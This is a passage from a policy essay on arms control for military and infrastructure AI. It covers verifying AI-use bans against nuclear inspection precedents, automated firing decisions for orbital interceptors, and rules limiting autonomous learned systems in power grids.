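Inspectors do better when tips guide their choice of sites. If a tip narrowed the search to 20 sites that included all 5 offenders, inspectors who visited those 20 and had a 30% chance of recognizing each offender would find at least one 83% of the time, as often as if they had visited all 100. Baker concludes that the IAEA needs tips from intelligence agencies when it looks for undeclared facilities. An accusation is also more credible when IAEA inspections support it than when it comes only from a rival's spies.

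An engineer who installed AI in a military system can report it without showing anyone the code. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence among six possible layers of verification for large AI projects. They think these three could be ready soonest because they need no new technology. How well the methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues doubt the methods would be reliable for small uses of AI, since few people need to be involved.

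Gubrud and Altmann are more optimistic about verifying a ban on autonomous weapons, which they expect to need extensive development and testing that would be hard to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they argue that national intelligence should reveal any forbidden activity large enough to be a significant strategic threat.

These views may both be right, but for different uses of AI. Replacing the software that combines satellite and radar signals would require trials and involve contractors and newly trained crews, any of whom might reveal the change. An intelligence analyst can consult a language model without anyone else's help.

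These methods can also be the most intrusive, because the host does not control what a source reveals. A whistleblower in a nuclear command post would risk a long prison sentence, or worse, and might have few safe ways to contact a foreign inspector. A state that broke into a rival's command network to look for AI might seem to be preparing to disable the network, and could start the kind of crisis the treaty was meant to prevent.

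### What nuclear inspectors can measure

Nuclear inspectors have found ways to check warheads without learning how they work. New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, let inspectors look inside the front end of a missile to count the warheads, but the host first put a soft cover over the contents to hide their technical details.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was harder to verify because it banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring their neutron emissions, which differed because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads.

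In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that would reveal even less. Inspectors would send neutrons through a warhead and through a trusted reference warhead, using detectors the host had preloaded with the reverse of the expected pattern. If the two warheads matched, every detector would show the same total apart from random noise. The inspectors would learn that the warhead was genuine but nothing about its design.

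These measurements are possible because warheads contain uranium or plutonium, whose physical properties the owner cannot change. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet give evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

A hash could partly replace the reference warhead. A host could use it to prove that 100 consoles run the same program as one reference console without revealing the program. The inspectors would still have to know that the reference console was free of AI. With warheads, they could choose a reference at random from missiles on duty, because a state is very unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. Choosing a console at random would give them a typical one, but all the consoles might contain AI.

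Daley calls the general requirement "filterability", meaning that the equipment itself should separate proof of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. The soft cover over a warhead meets this requirement with a piece of material. Daley considers it unproven that anyone could meet it when monitoring a hostile state's large AI data centres, and launch software seems harder still.

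The political lessons of nuclear inspection may carry over better than the techniques. Baker finds that the strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. States could try glass boxes on armed drones before proposing them for a nuclear command post. Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI agreements, but only those that cover training models on very large numbers of specialised chips.

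### Why most research counts chips

Most research on verifying AI agreements deals with large-scale training. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) treats computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because the most advanced AI requires it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* covers ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on locating chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming that tests of a model are authentic. Focusing on computing power makes sense for an agreement that limits how capable AI can become, because few companies can make the chips and inspectors can count them, whereas algorithms and data are much harder to track.

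A small model running in a bunker is harder to detect than large-scale AI use, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues define as thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand chips running for three months would use about 4.4 million chip-hours. One chip running in a bunker for a year would use 8,760, or 0.2% of that. Inspectors who could account for 99% of the computing in a large data centre would still miss an amount that small.

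Records of training would not help much either. A state could train a model in a declared data centre, in full view of inspectors, or download one that a company had published, and then copy the file to its command posts. Baker, Kulp and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

They suggest that two of their layers, security features inside the chips and taps on the network links between chips, might cover even small uses of the most powerful models. Developers would encrypt every copy of a model so that only monitored chips could run it. But somebody would have to control every copy from the day the model was trained, and armed forces would have to accept monitored chips in their command posts. The method also could not cover models that are already public or small ones trained on ordinary computers.

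For a domain exclusion, it would be more useful to find out how well inspectors can recognise AI and how easily a host can fake a human decision. Altmann proposes testing glass boxes first in simulations and then, with governments' help, on real hardware. Britain and Norway have similarly practised nuclear warhead inspections on a mock weapon, so that nobody had to reveal a real design. Two governments could build a mock launch console and have one team hide AI in it while the other looks for it. The results would replace the invented 30% in the sampling example with a measured figure.

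## AI in orbital weapons

The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit but allows conventional ones, and governments have become more open about having them. On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States has weapons in orbit, which it had never acknowledged. The following month, China reportedly fired a projectile from a satellite at a missile in flight. The pressure to let software decide whether to fire is stronger with orbital weapons than in nuclear command, because a defender trying to hit a missile soon after launch has almost no time to think.

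### What is in orbit and what is planned

Inspector satellites can change orbit to approach other spacecraft, which they can then photograph, repair, push or interfere with. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026), China, Russia and the United States probably all have such satellites. In March 2025 an American general accused China of "practicing dogfighting" in low orbit. The Pentagon is also buying satellites to watch other spacecraft in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon taps Northrop Grumman, True Anomaly for recon satellites*.

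Jammers drown out a satellite's signals with radio noise. They leave no debris, and the effect stops when the operator turns them off. The best-known ones are on the ground, but a jammer in orbit could work much closer to its target. Meink did not say what the American weapons do, so they could be jammers or weapons that fire projectiles.

Space-based interceptors are small rockets that would wait in orbit to hit missiles. They are part of Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. In April 2026 the US Space Force named 12 companies, including SpaceX, Lockheed Martin and Anduril, that would develop prototypes. Their 20 contracts are worth up to $3.2 billion in total.

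The companies pay for their own prototypes and compete for prizes in four stages. They must test a design and its components, build something that can go into space, show that it works there, and then show that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in August that all 12 were moving on to the second stage. According to Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026), flight tests should start in 2027. The Space Force promises an "initial capability" in 2028, but the competition's plan has no interceptions until June 2029. Guetlein will decide whether to produce the interceptors only after the companies show that they are effective and affordable.

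The command software is further along. The first large tests of Golden Dome checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). In November the programme's deputy director said the command system had "passed with flying colors", though DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) says few details are public. The Pentagon hopes to finish the whole shield in 2035. Guetlein puts its cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

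China's test became public in December 2026. Three people told Reuters that the satellite Shiyan-33 had fired at a missile launched from Earth, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). They did not say whether it hit the missile. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, confirmed on 5 December that China had used a weapon from space, but described the launch from the ground as an attempt to mask the test. Altman (2026), in *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test*, points out that Paparo's description leaves unclear whether the missile was a target.

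### How many seconds a person would have

An interceptor in orbit would be most useful during the boost phase, the three to five minutes when a missile's engines are burning. The missile is bright and easy to find then, and it has not yet released its warheads or decoys.

Suppose a missile burns for 180 seconds and the defender needs 45 seconds to detect and track it. The nearest interceptor is 500 km away and flies at 5 km per second, so it needs 100 seconds to get there. The time left to decide whether to fire is

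180 − 45 − 100 = 35 seconds

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of defences against North Korea, uses less generous figures. North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds, but the defender has to hit it by 165 seconds at the latest. The defender can work out where to aim 45 seconds after launch. The study's space-based interceptor flies at 4 km per second, so it takes 125 seconds to cover 500 km. The sum becomes

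165 − 45 − 125 = −5 seconds

The interceptor would arrive five seconds late even if the defender fired it immediately. The older, liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds. In the study, the defender is ready to fire 65 seconds after launch and can intercept the missile until 285 seconds, which leaves 95 seconds for a decision after subtracting the interceptor's flight time over the same distance. These estimates are slightly optimistic because they assume the interceptor flies at full speed from the start.

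The defender can gain time by putting more interceptors in orbit, so that one is always closer. If people take *d* seconds to decide, an interceptor can reach a Hwasong-18 from a distance of about

*R* = 4 × (120 − *d*) km

With no decision time, *R* is 480 km, and with 30 seconds it is 360 km. Each interceptor covers an area proportional to the square of *R*, so a defender who takes 30 seconds to decide needs about (480/360)² ≈ 1.8 times as many interceptors. The physicists' fuller calculation gives 2.25 times, partly because it includes the time spent accelerating.

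| North Korean attack | Interceptors needed with no decision time | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel missile | 400 | 500 |
| One solid-fuel missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten liquid-fuel missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Ten solid-fuel missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The numbers are large because satellites keep moving and most are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. They are based on interceptors that never fail and a defense that does not cover Alaska or the northern edge of the United States.

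Giving a person thirty seconds to decide whether to fire at one solid-fuel missile would therefore require 2,000 extra interceptors. With the platforms that carry them, these would weigh about 1,200 tonnes and cost between $38 billion and $65 billion at the older government prices in the study. At the price per tonne of SpaceX's Starlink satellites, they would cost under $4 billion, though the physicists doubt that hardware built so cheaply would be reliable enough for missile defence. Automatic firing is thus partly a way to save money, and cheaper launches would weaken the case for it.

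An officer could also order the interceptor to miss after it fires, since it would be in flight for up to two minutes. This would waste an interceptor whenever the alarm was false, and the enemy would try to jam the order. But it would keep a human "on the loop", in the Pentagon's phrase, without needing thousands more satellites. The time pressure is much lower for interceptors that hit warheads later in flight, since that phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes.

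Automatic firing does not require AI in the modern sense. An ordinary program could fire whenever a track met fixed conditions, and Russia's Perimeter system could largely have done the same with nuclear forces. AI might be more useful for estimating the missile's path sooner or recognising a harmless space launch. The physicists think machine learning could add to the time available, though nobody has worked out how much. A ban on all AI in missile defence might therefore leave a human with fewer seconds to act.

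### Three possible exclusions

A treaty could ban orbital weapons altogether, AI that selects and fires at targets without human involvement, or AI that steers a satellite close to another state's satellite. These bans differ in how much of a breach outsiders could see.

| Exclusion | Visible from outside | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Any weapon in orbit | Launches, orbits, tests and some external features | The purpose of a satellite that has never fired |
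| AI that selects and fires | The shot, and perhaps how quickly it followed the target's launch | Whether a person approved it |
| AI that steers close to another state's satellite | The approach | Whether software or a controller chose it |

Shiyan-33 is a useful test case for the first row. Radar recorded it making small changes of altitude around the time of the test, and a commercial satellite photographed it from about 50 km away, showing its solar panels and what seem to be movable thrusters. None of this proves that it is a weapon, and Chinese state media had described its mission as research on the space environment. Observers on the ground could verify a ban on testing orbital weapons much more easily than a ban on having them.

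The size of a missile shield would make a ban easier to verify, because nobody could hide 1,600 interceptors and a handful would stop very few missiles. American officials made a similar argument about orbital bombs in 1966. But a few interceptors could seriously damage satellites. The physicists expect them to be potent anti-satellite weapons, possibly able to reach geosynchronous orbit, and warn that a small test group could push other countries to arm in space. A treaty that let each side keep a few interceptors for research would leave both risks in place.

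AI that selects targets and fires is software, so outside observers could find only indirect evidence of it. They might time a shot and conclude that no person could have reacted so fast, or use the size of a constellation to estimate roughly how much decision time its designers had allowed. Neither would prove that AI made the decision, because an officer might have authorised the shot in advance. Checking further would require inspecting the software, which is difficult because military systems are closed.

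### Satellites that have to look after themselves

A ban on autonomous manoeuvres would also prohibit software that helps satellites avoid collisions. Two satellites in low orbit can approach each other at more than 10 km per second. A ground controller may have only about ten minutes to communicate with a low satellite as it passes overhead, unless other satellites relay the messages. Operators of large constellations therefore let software plan and carry out many of the small avoidance burns.

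Satellites also have to deal with faults before anyone can help. A satellite that starts to tumble may lose sunlight on its panels and drain its batteries. The onboard computer usually responds by entering a "safe mode", in which it shuts down nonessential equipment, points the panels at the Sun and waits for instructions. If a rule required a person to approve every such step, operators would lose satellites.

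Software that calculates how to avoid another satellite can also be used to intercept one, and a repair craft that docks by itself uses much the same sensors and thrusters as a craft that grabs an enemy satellite. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the technology has low distinguishability, meaning that its peaceful and military uses are hard to tell apart. Navigation software is also integrated into almost every modern satellite. A treaty that tried to separate permitted from forbidden autonomy would probably have to do so line by line in the code.

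### Rules about behaviour

Negotiators could avoid most of this by regulating where satellites go. A treaty could bar states from deliberately bringing a satellite within 50 km of another state's satellite without two days' notice and the owner's consent. Radars and telescopes could detect many breaches, and the rule would apply whether a person or a program steered the satellite. A state would be as responsible for a mistake by its software as for an order it gave.

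An approach rule would also give some warning. An inspector satellite closing at 10 metres per second takes about 83 minutes to cross 50 km, which is enough time to call its owner or start moving the targeted satellite away. Rules for nuclear launches might give no such warning. Neither would an approach rule if the attacker used a fast interceptor, which at 4 km per second would cross the same distance in 12.5 seconds. A jammer might not need to come within 50 km at all.

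A 50 km limit could apply only when one satellite deliberately approaches or follows another, because satellites on crossing orbits often pass closer than that by chance. Commercial companies that photograph other satellites would want an exception, as would a state that wanted to check a suspect satellite for a nuclear warhead, which could require a very close approach. Requiring the owner's consent would let the owner block such an inspection, so the treaty might instead allow inspections after notice, at a low speed and by an agreed route.

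A rule of this kind would reduce the chance that an ordinary manoeuvre starts a fight, though it would leave weapons in orbit and would not reveal what they were programmed to do. While few states have orbital interceptors, a fight started by an ordinary manoeuvre may be the more likely danger.

### Two approaches to arms control in space

Russia and China prefer to ban the weapons, and in 2008 they proposed a treaty, which they revised in 2014. Their draft would forbid placing weapons in space and using or threatening force against objects there. It defines a weapon in space as an object made or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects. It counts a weapon as placed in space even if it follows only part of an orbit, which would settle the old dispute over the Soviet bombardment system.

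The draft does not prohibit states from building and keeping anti-satellite missiles on the ground. It also leaves verification to a possible later agreement. The United States objects to both gaps, and the second is serious because the draft's definition of a weapon depends on purpose. A repair satellite with a robotic arm would be legal until its owner converted it into a weapon, which might require only new software.

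Western governments have generally preferred rules about what states do. In April 2022, the United States pledged to stop testing ground-launched missiles that destroy satellites. That December, the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same, with China and Russia voting against. Such tests are easy to detect and have lasting effects. When China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in 2007, the collision created 3,536 pieces of debris large enough to track, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024).

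The test moratorium also has gaps. It would not have covered the reported Chinese test in October 2026, because the projectile came from a satellite and the reported target was a missile. It does not cover Golden Dome's planned interceptions either. States can also learn much of what they need from missile-defence tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* finds that a country with advanced missile defences could turn them against satellites without much difficulty, depending on the satellites' altitude.

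Each side's proposal leaves room for its own weapons. The Russian-Chinese draft would outlaw Golden Dome's interceptors but permit ground-based missiles, while the Western rules would restrict tests of those missiles and permit the interceptors. If the reports about Shiyan-33 are right, China has now tested a weapon that its own draft would ban from orbit. Meink said in December that the United States had long restrained its work on space weapons to discourage others, and that it would now be "irresponsible" not to prepare to defend itself.

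Even so, the United States would arguably lose little by giving up interceptors. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) calls them an expensive and brittle defence that Russia and China could easily get round. An attacker can add a missile for roughly $20 million, and the physicists estimate that matching it would cost the defender up to 1,000 times as much. But the US government is paying 12 companies to find out whether they can do better, and it is unlikely to accept a ban before it knows.

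### The United Nations talks

An earlier UN working group on responsible behaviour in space ended in 2023 without an agreed report. The General Assembly then created two new groups, each closer to one camp's approach, and later merged them. The combined group deals with preventing an arms race in outer space "in all its aspects", so it can discuss both weapons and behaviour. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028, after which governments should have recommendations.

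The old disagreement continued in the merged group. Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* describes how it stalled the first session, in April 2025. Jessica West, who studies space security, saw only cautious progress that July. At the third session, held in Geneva from 6 to 10 July 2026, the Philippines supported protecting the space services that civilians and aid agencies use, and restraint in activities that might interfere with them, according to its space agency, PhilSA (2026).

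Russia also promotes a pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space, though the Soviet Union and the United States have both already done so. Another draft resolution on the pledge went before the UN General Assembly in 2025.

None of the main texts mentions AI. The 1967 treaty and the Russian-Chinese draft cover weapons, and the 2022 resolution covers tests. Diplomats could add a sentence requiring human approval before a satellite fires, but the five-second shortfall in the boost phase would make that requirement hard to meet. They would have to decide whether an order given in advance, or a chance to call the interceptor off, counts as approval. The working group is due to finish in 2028, the year the Space Force hopes to demonstrate its first interceptors.

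## Autonomous AI in critical infrastructure

Parts of a power grid must respond even faster than an orbital interceptor, which may leave a person no time to decide. Engineers automated the grid's fastest decisions about a century ago, so a rule against autonomous AI in critical infrastructure (the networks that supply electricity, water, communications and other essentials) would have to exempt a great deal of older automation.

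Such a rule would apply to operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as turbines, valves and switches. AI would count as autonomous if it could change what the equipment does without a person approving the change or being able to stop it in time.

### From milliseconds to weeks

A grid stores little energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. If they don't match, the frequency of the alternating current drifts from its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second, and equipment starts disconnecting to prevent damage.

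The fastest decisions concern faults. When a tree touches a power line, the current surges, and a protective relay signals a circuit breaker to open within tens of milliseconds. Early relays did this with magnets and springs. Balancing supply and demand is slower. Turbines adjust automatically within seconds, and a central computer sends power stations new targets every few seconds, as analogue machines did in the 1950s. In many electricity markets, a program recalculates which stations should run and at what output about every five minutes, a step called dispatch. Staff plan maintenance weeks ahead.

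| Task | Time available | Automation before machine learning | Learned systems now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty line | Tens of milliseconds | Relays with fixed settings | Small models in some controllers that flag anomalies |
| Balancing supply and demand | Seconds | Turbine governors, central control signals | Predictions of how the frequency will move |
| Dispatching power stations | Minutes | Optimisation programs that staff can override | Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine |
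| Planning maintenance | Weeks | Fixed inspection schedules | Predictions of which parts will fail |

Machine-learning systems in critical infrastructure mostly predict and advise. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes the same pattern in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance it wrote with eight US and foreign partner agencies. The guidance places predictive models close to the equipment and language models mainly in the business offices, where they work on data exported from the control network. But some modern controllers already run small trained models that balance loads or keep a process in a safe state. Manufacturers also build AI into equipment, so an operator could acquire it through a routine replacement.

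### Where a rule could begin

A ban on "AI" might shut down automation that the electricity supply depends on. CISA and its partners classify some conventional control programs and safety systems as AI that does not learn. A sensible rule would cover only systems that learn from data, including language models and the agents built on them.

A treaty could not require a person to approve every automated action on a power grid, because nobody can approve a protective relay's decision in 50 milliseconds. For decisions that fast, it could require fixed logic that engineers have tested and forbid any learned system to override it. Dispatch, which sets how much power each plant generates, allows minutes for a decision, so a person has time to reject a plan. However, someone who receives a new plan every five minutes may soon stop reading them closely.

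Slow decisions can also be dangerous. On 9 November 1965 a relay at a power station in Ontario disconnected a line that was carrying a normal load, because engineers had set the relay too low years before. The neighbouring lines overloaded, and about 30 million people in Canada and the United States lost power. An AI used in an office to calculate relay settings, with weeks to do so, could cause the same kind of accident.

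A workable rule might therefore forbid a learned system from opening breakers, changing protection settings or issuing dispatch orders unless a qualified person could stop it in time and a conventional controller kept its commands within fixed limits. Nobody could intervene in time on the fastest tasks, so the rule would exclude learned systems from them. Forecasts and maintenance advice would remain legal. They would also be the main loophole, because a bad forecast can produce a bad dispatch order that a person then approves, just as a president could approve a bad option drafted by software.

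### What existing rules require

None of the main existing rules excludes AI from infrastructure outright. The broadest, the European Union's AI Act, classes AI as "high-risk" if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems are legal, but their suppliers must manage the risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027, a delay partly due to late technical standards.

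Much depends on the meaning of "safety component". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would limit the term to AI that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and only where a national government has designated the operator as critical. AI that merely improves efficiency or is used solely for cybersecurity would not qualify.

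The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page for companies, gives examples that show how narrow this distinction is. AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown is high-risk. AI that warns the control room of a coming outage, so that staff can switch loads in time, is not, though the two could be nearly the same program. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. It accepts that the system's errors could affect grid stability, but considers the link to any harm indirect.

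That last example may no longer hold under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, two months after the draft guidelines. Under the amendment, AI used solely for non-safety optimisation or automation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The exception is the better test for a domain exclusion because it depends on the consequences of failure. The other test depends on the purpose the supplier declares, a weakness it shares with the Latin American nuclear treaty's original definition of a weapon.

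In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners come closer to an exclusion, writing that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology because the models can invent plausible but false information. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. They also advise operators to set thresholds at which conventional automation takes over, and to keep a way to return to manual control.

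Nuclear power plants have the strictest binding rules, though these do not mention AI. Long-standing American regulations let only licensed operators handle a power reactor's controls, and anyone using other equipment that could change the reactor's power needs a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. Automatic systems can shut the reactor down in an emergency, but they must be independent enough that one fault does not disable them all. An AI running a reactor alone could hardly satisfy these rules. Because the regulations specify who may act, they have most of the effect of an exclusion without having to define the forbidden software. AI can still be used elsewhere in a plant, and in 2024 the owner of Diablo Canyon, in California, began installing a generative AI tool to search its technical documents.

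As introduced in 2025, a Montana bill would have required any operator that let AI control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The operator would also have had to test a plan for operating without the AI. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that legislators removed the shutdown requirement before the governor signed the bill on 16 April.

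The enacted version, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator writes after deploying the AI. It exempts language tools that give information or recommendations, provided their terms of use forbid unlawful content. A chatbot advising a power station's staff could therefore be exempt, although CISA and its partners trust language models least. The act also makes a future exclusion harder, because any state restriction on the lawful use of computing must now be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The original bill listed returning infrastructure to human control as such an interest, but the final text does not. Federal law can still override the act.

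### Running a grid and attacking one

A state could promise not to let AI run its own power grid, or promise not to use AI to attack another country's grid. It could keep either promise while breaking the other, though people often discuss them as one commitment. The promise about its own grid is a safety measure that the state might want whatever its rivals do, and its own regulators can check compliance. The promise not to attack is a limit that rivals accept on how they treat each other, and evidence of a breach usually comes after the damage.

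In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states behave in cyberspace. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the norms, and members endorsed them again in 2021.

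On the day of the 2015 resolution, hackers took over control computers at Ukrainian electricity companies and opened the breakers, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A year later, malicious software blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over these and other attacks, which Russia denies carrying out. In 2024 American agencies and their allies accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American energy and water networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the United States was placing malicious code in Russia's grid.

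This is a poor record, partly because of the norm's wording. The norm covers intentional damage, so it does not clearly forbid planting software for later use. There is also no international body that decides who carried out an attack. The norm is still of some use because it gives governments an agreed standard to cite when they accuse one another.

Mentioning AI in the main prohibition would add little, since a blackout is as harmful when people cause it as when software does. A ban only on attacks that use AI would leave human hackers free to do the same thing. The word "intentionally" could become a loophole. If a state released an AI agent against a military network and the agent spread to a hospital's power supply, the state could say it never meant to harm the hospital. Governments could close this loophole by agreeing that each state is responsible for any damage its AI agents cause.

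### Efficiency and defence

Barring AI from controlling infrastructure means giving up some of its benefits. In 2018 Google let an AI system run the cooling at several of its data centres, within limits its engineers had set and with staff able to take over. Within nine months the saving in cooling energy rose from 12% to about 30%. Power grids may offer similar opportunities as millions of batteries, electric cars and solar panels connect to them, because people can't direct that many devices one by one. Less would be lost if the rule still allowed AI to make forecasts, and a system with firm limits and human supervisors, like Google's, might be legal for the slower tasks.

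A more serious objection is that operators may need AI to defend against hackers, because an attacker using AI could move through a network faster than a security team could respond. The European and Montana rules both allow for cybersecurity software, and an exclusion could do the same by letting AI block an account or isolate a computer but not operate a breaker. That boundary is imperfect, because isolating the wrong computer could leave the control room unable to see part of the grid.

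Keeping AI out of infrastructure could also help with recovery from outages. Ukrainian crews restored power in 2015 by driving to substations and closing breakers by hand. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails.

### When every operator uses the same model

Suppose ten grid operators each use AI that has a 1% chance of making a dangerous error during a heatwave. If their errors are independent, the chance that five or more make one together is almost exactly

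252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.000000024

or about 1 in 40 million. (There are 252 ways to choose five operators out of ten.) If all ten use the same model and it misreads the heatwave in the same way everywhere, the chance is 1 in 100. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, so tests of each operator separately would not reveal the difference.

Even if only a tenth of the risk came from a fault that all ten shared, the chance of a joint failure would be about 1 in 1,000, some 40,000 times higher than if their errors were independent.

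A power grid can absorb only a limited loss of power at once. Continental Europe keeps fast reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of two very large nuclear reactors. If each error took 700 megawatts off the grid, the reserves could cover four simultaneous errors but not five.

Germany had a similar problem without AI. Its technical rules once required small solar installations to disconnect if the grid frequency reached 50.2 cycles per second. That was harmless when there were few of them. By about 2011 there were so many that a minor disturbance on a sunny day could have cut far more than 3,000 megawatts of supply at once, and the government had the settings changed at more than 300,000 installations.

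A shared model also has advantages. Its developer can test it more thoroughly than ten small teams could test ten models, and can correct a fault for all users at once, though a faulty correction would spread just as widely. Buying from different suppliers may not remove the risk, since their products could be built on the same model or trained on much the same data.

### A disturbance that crosses borders

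At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. According to the European network operators' investigation, the voltage in Spain had risen too high, and generators disconnected automatically to protect themselves. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher, which made more generators disconnect. The links to France and Morocco then disconnected, and the peninsula's grid collapsed less than half a minute after the first large loss of generation. The investigators traced the blackout to several weaknesses, mainly in how the system controlled voltage, and did not attribute it to AI.

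The grid collapse began in Spain, but it also took down Portugal's grid and briefly cut power to a small area of France. Portuguese rules about software could not have prevented the outage in Portugal. If AI ever caused a similar failure, a country that had kept AI out of its own grid could still lose power because a neighbour had allowed it.

Shared grids also transmit smaller failures. In early 2018 a dispute between Serbia and Kosovo left their part of the grid short of power for weeks. The grid's frequency fell very slightly across 25 countries, and clocks that kept time by it lost almost six minutes.

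A country could protect itself by cutting the connection, but it would lose trade and emergency help, such as the power from France and Morocco that Spain used to restart its grid. The connection also gives existing members some leverage over newcomers. Ukraine spent years preparing to meet the European operators' technical conditions before it joined their grid in March 2022, and such conditions could include rules on AI.

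### Treaty, standards or domestic law

An arms control treaty seems a poor way to keep AI from running power grids. Foreign inspectors would need to see how the control systems connect, and CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams and equipment inventories are highly valuable to attackers. The trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between proving compliance and protecting secrets therefore applies to civilian grids. In Europe, even listing the sites would be a problem, because the European Commission does not expect operators to tell suppliers that the government has designated the operators as critical.

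Domestic regulators can usually get such information without giving it to a rival, and they can fine a company that breaks the rules. A government also has its own reasons to prevent blackouts, so it does not need a foreign promise in return. But domestic law does not bind other countries, and a legislature may prefer a weak rule, as Montana's did.

Common safety standards that each country enforces under its own law fit the problem best. North America already regulates its shared electric grid this way. In August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Alarm software had failed there, leaving control room operators unaware of the trouble. Congress then made reliability standards mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the standards, and authorities in the United States and most Canadian provinces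 enforce them.

A standard for AI could require a tested way to run the grid without AI, a requirement that Montana removed. It could also address correlated failures, a risk that no operator can see alone. Operators would report which models control their equipment. The body responsible for the shared grid would then limit the generating capacity that any one model controls to the size of the grid's reserve, which is 3,000 megawatts in continental Europe. Applying this cap would be harder than setting it, because suppliers would have to disclose which underlying models their products use.

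Countries that share no grid could borrow from the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. Its parties report on the safety of their own nuclear plants and question one another's reports, but no inspectors visit. A treaty is more useful for banning attacks on another country's grid, because no domestic regulator can enforce such a ban against a foreign government. Making the UN norm against such attacks binding would remove the excuse that it is voluntary, but it would not establish who carried out an attack, and governments that already deny breaking the norm could keep denying it.

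## How the cases compare

Four of the seven cases are treaties with decades of history. The other three are agreements about AI that nobody has signed, so their entries in the table are partly forecasts.

| Case | How clear is the boundary? | Can others see a breach? | What gets round it? | Who stays outside? | How much did the parties want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | Clear at 60° south; "peaceful purposes" is vague | Inspectors can go anywhere but seldom do | Equipment with military and scientific uses | Few states that matter | Little in 1959 |
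| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Clear for position, hidden for contents | Only a large deployment | Partial orbits, ordinary missiles | No nuclear-armed state | Little in 1967, perhaps more now |
| Seabed | Clear beyond 12 miles, except for vehicles | Only a large deployment | Submarines | France, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | Little in 1971; Russia may want it now |
| Nuclear-weapon-free zones | Clear on land, disputed at sea | Yes for bomb-making, no for visiting warheads | Foreign ships and bases | Nuclear powers, in part | Members had already decided against the bomb |
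| AI in nuclear command | Fairly clear for launch, poor for advice | Hardly at all | Advice that leaders approve | No treaty, only national statements that differ in wording; none known from Israel or North Korea | Little for launch, much for warning and planning |
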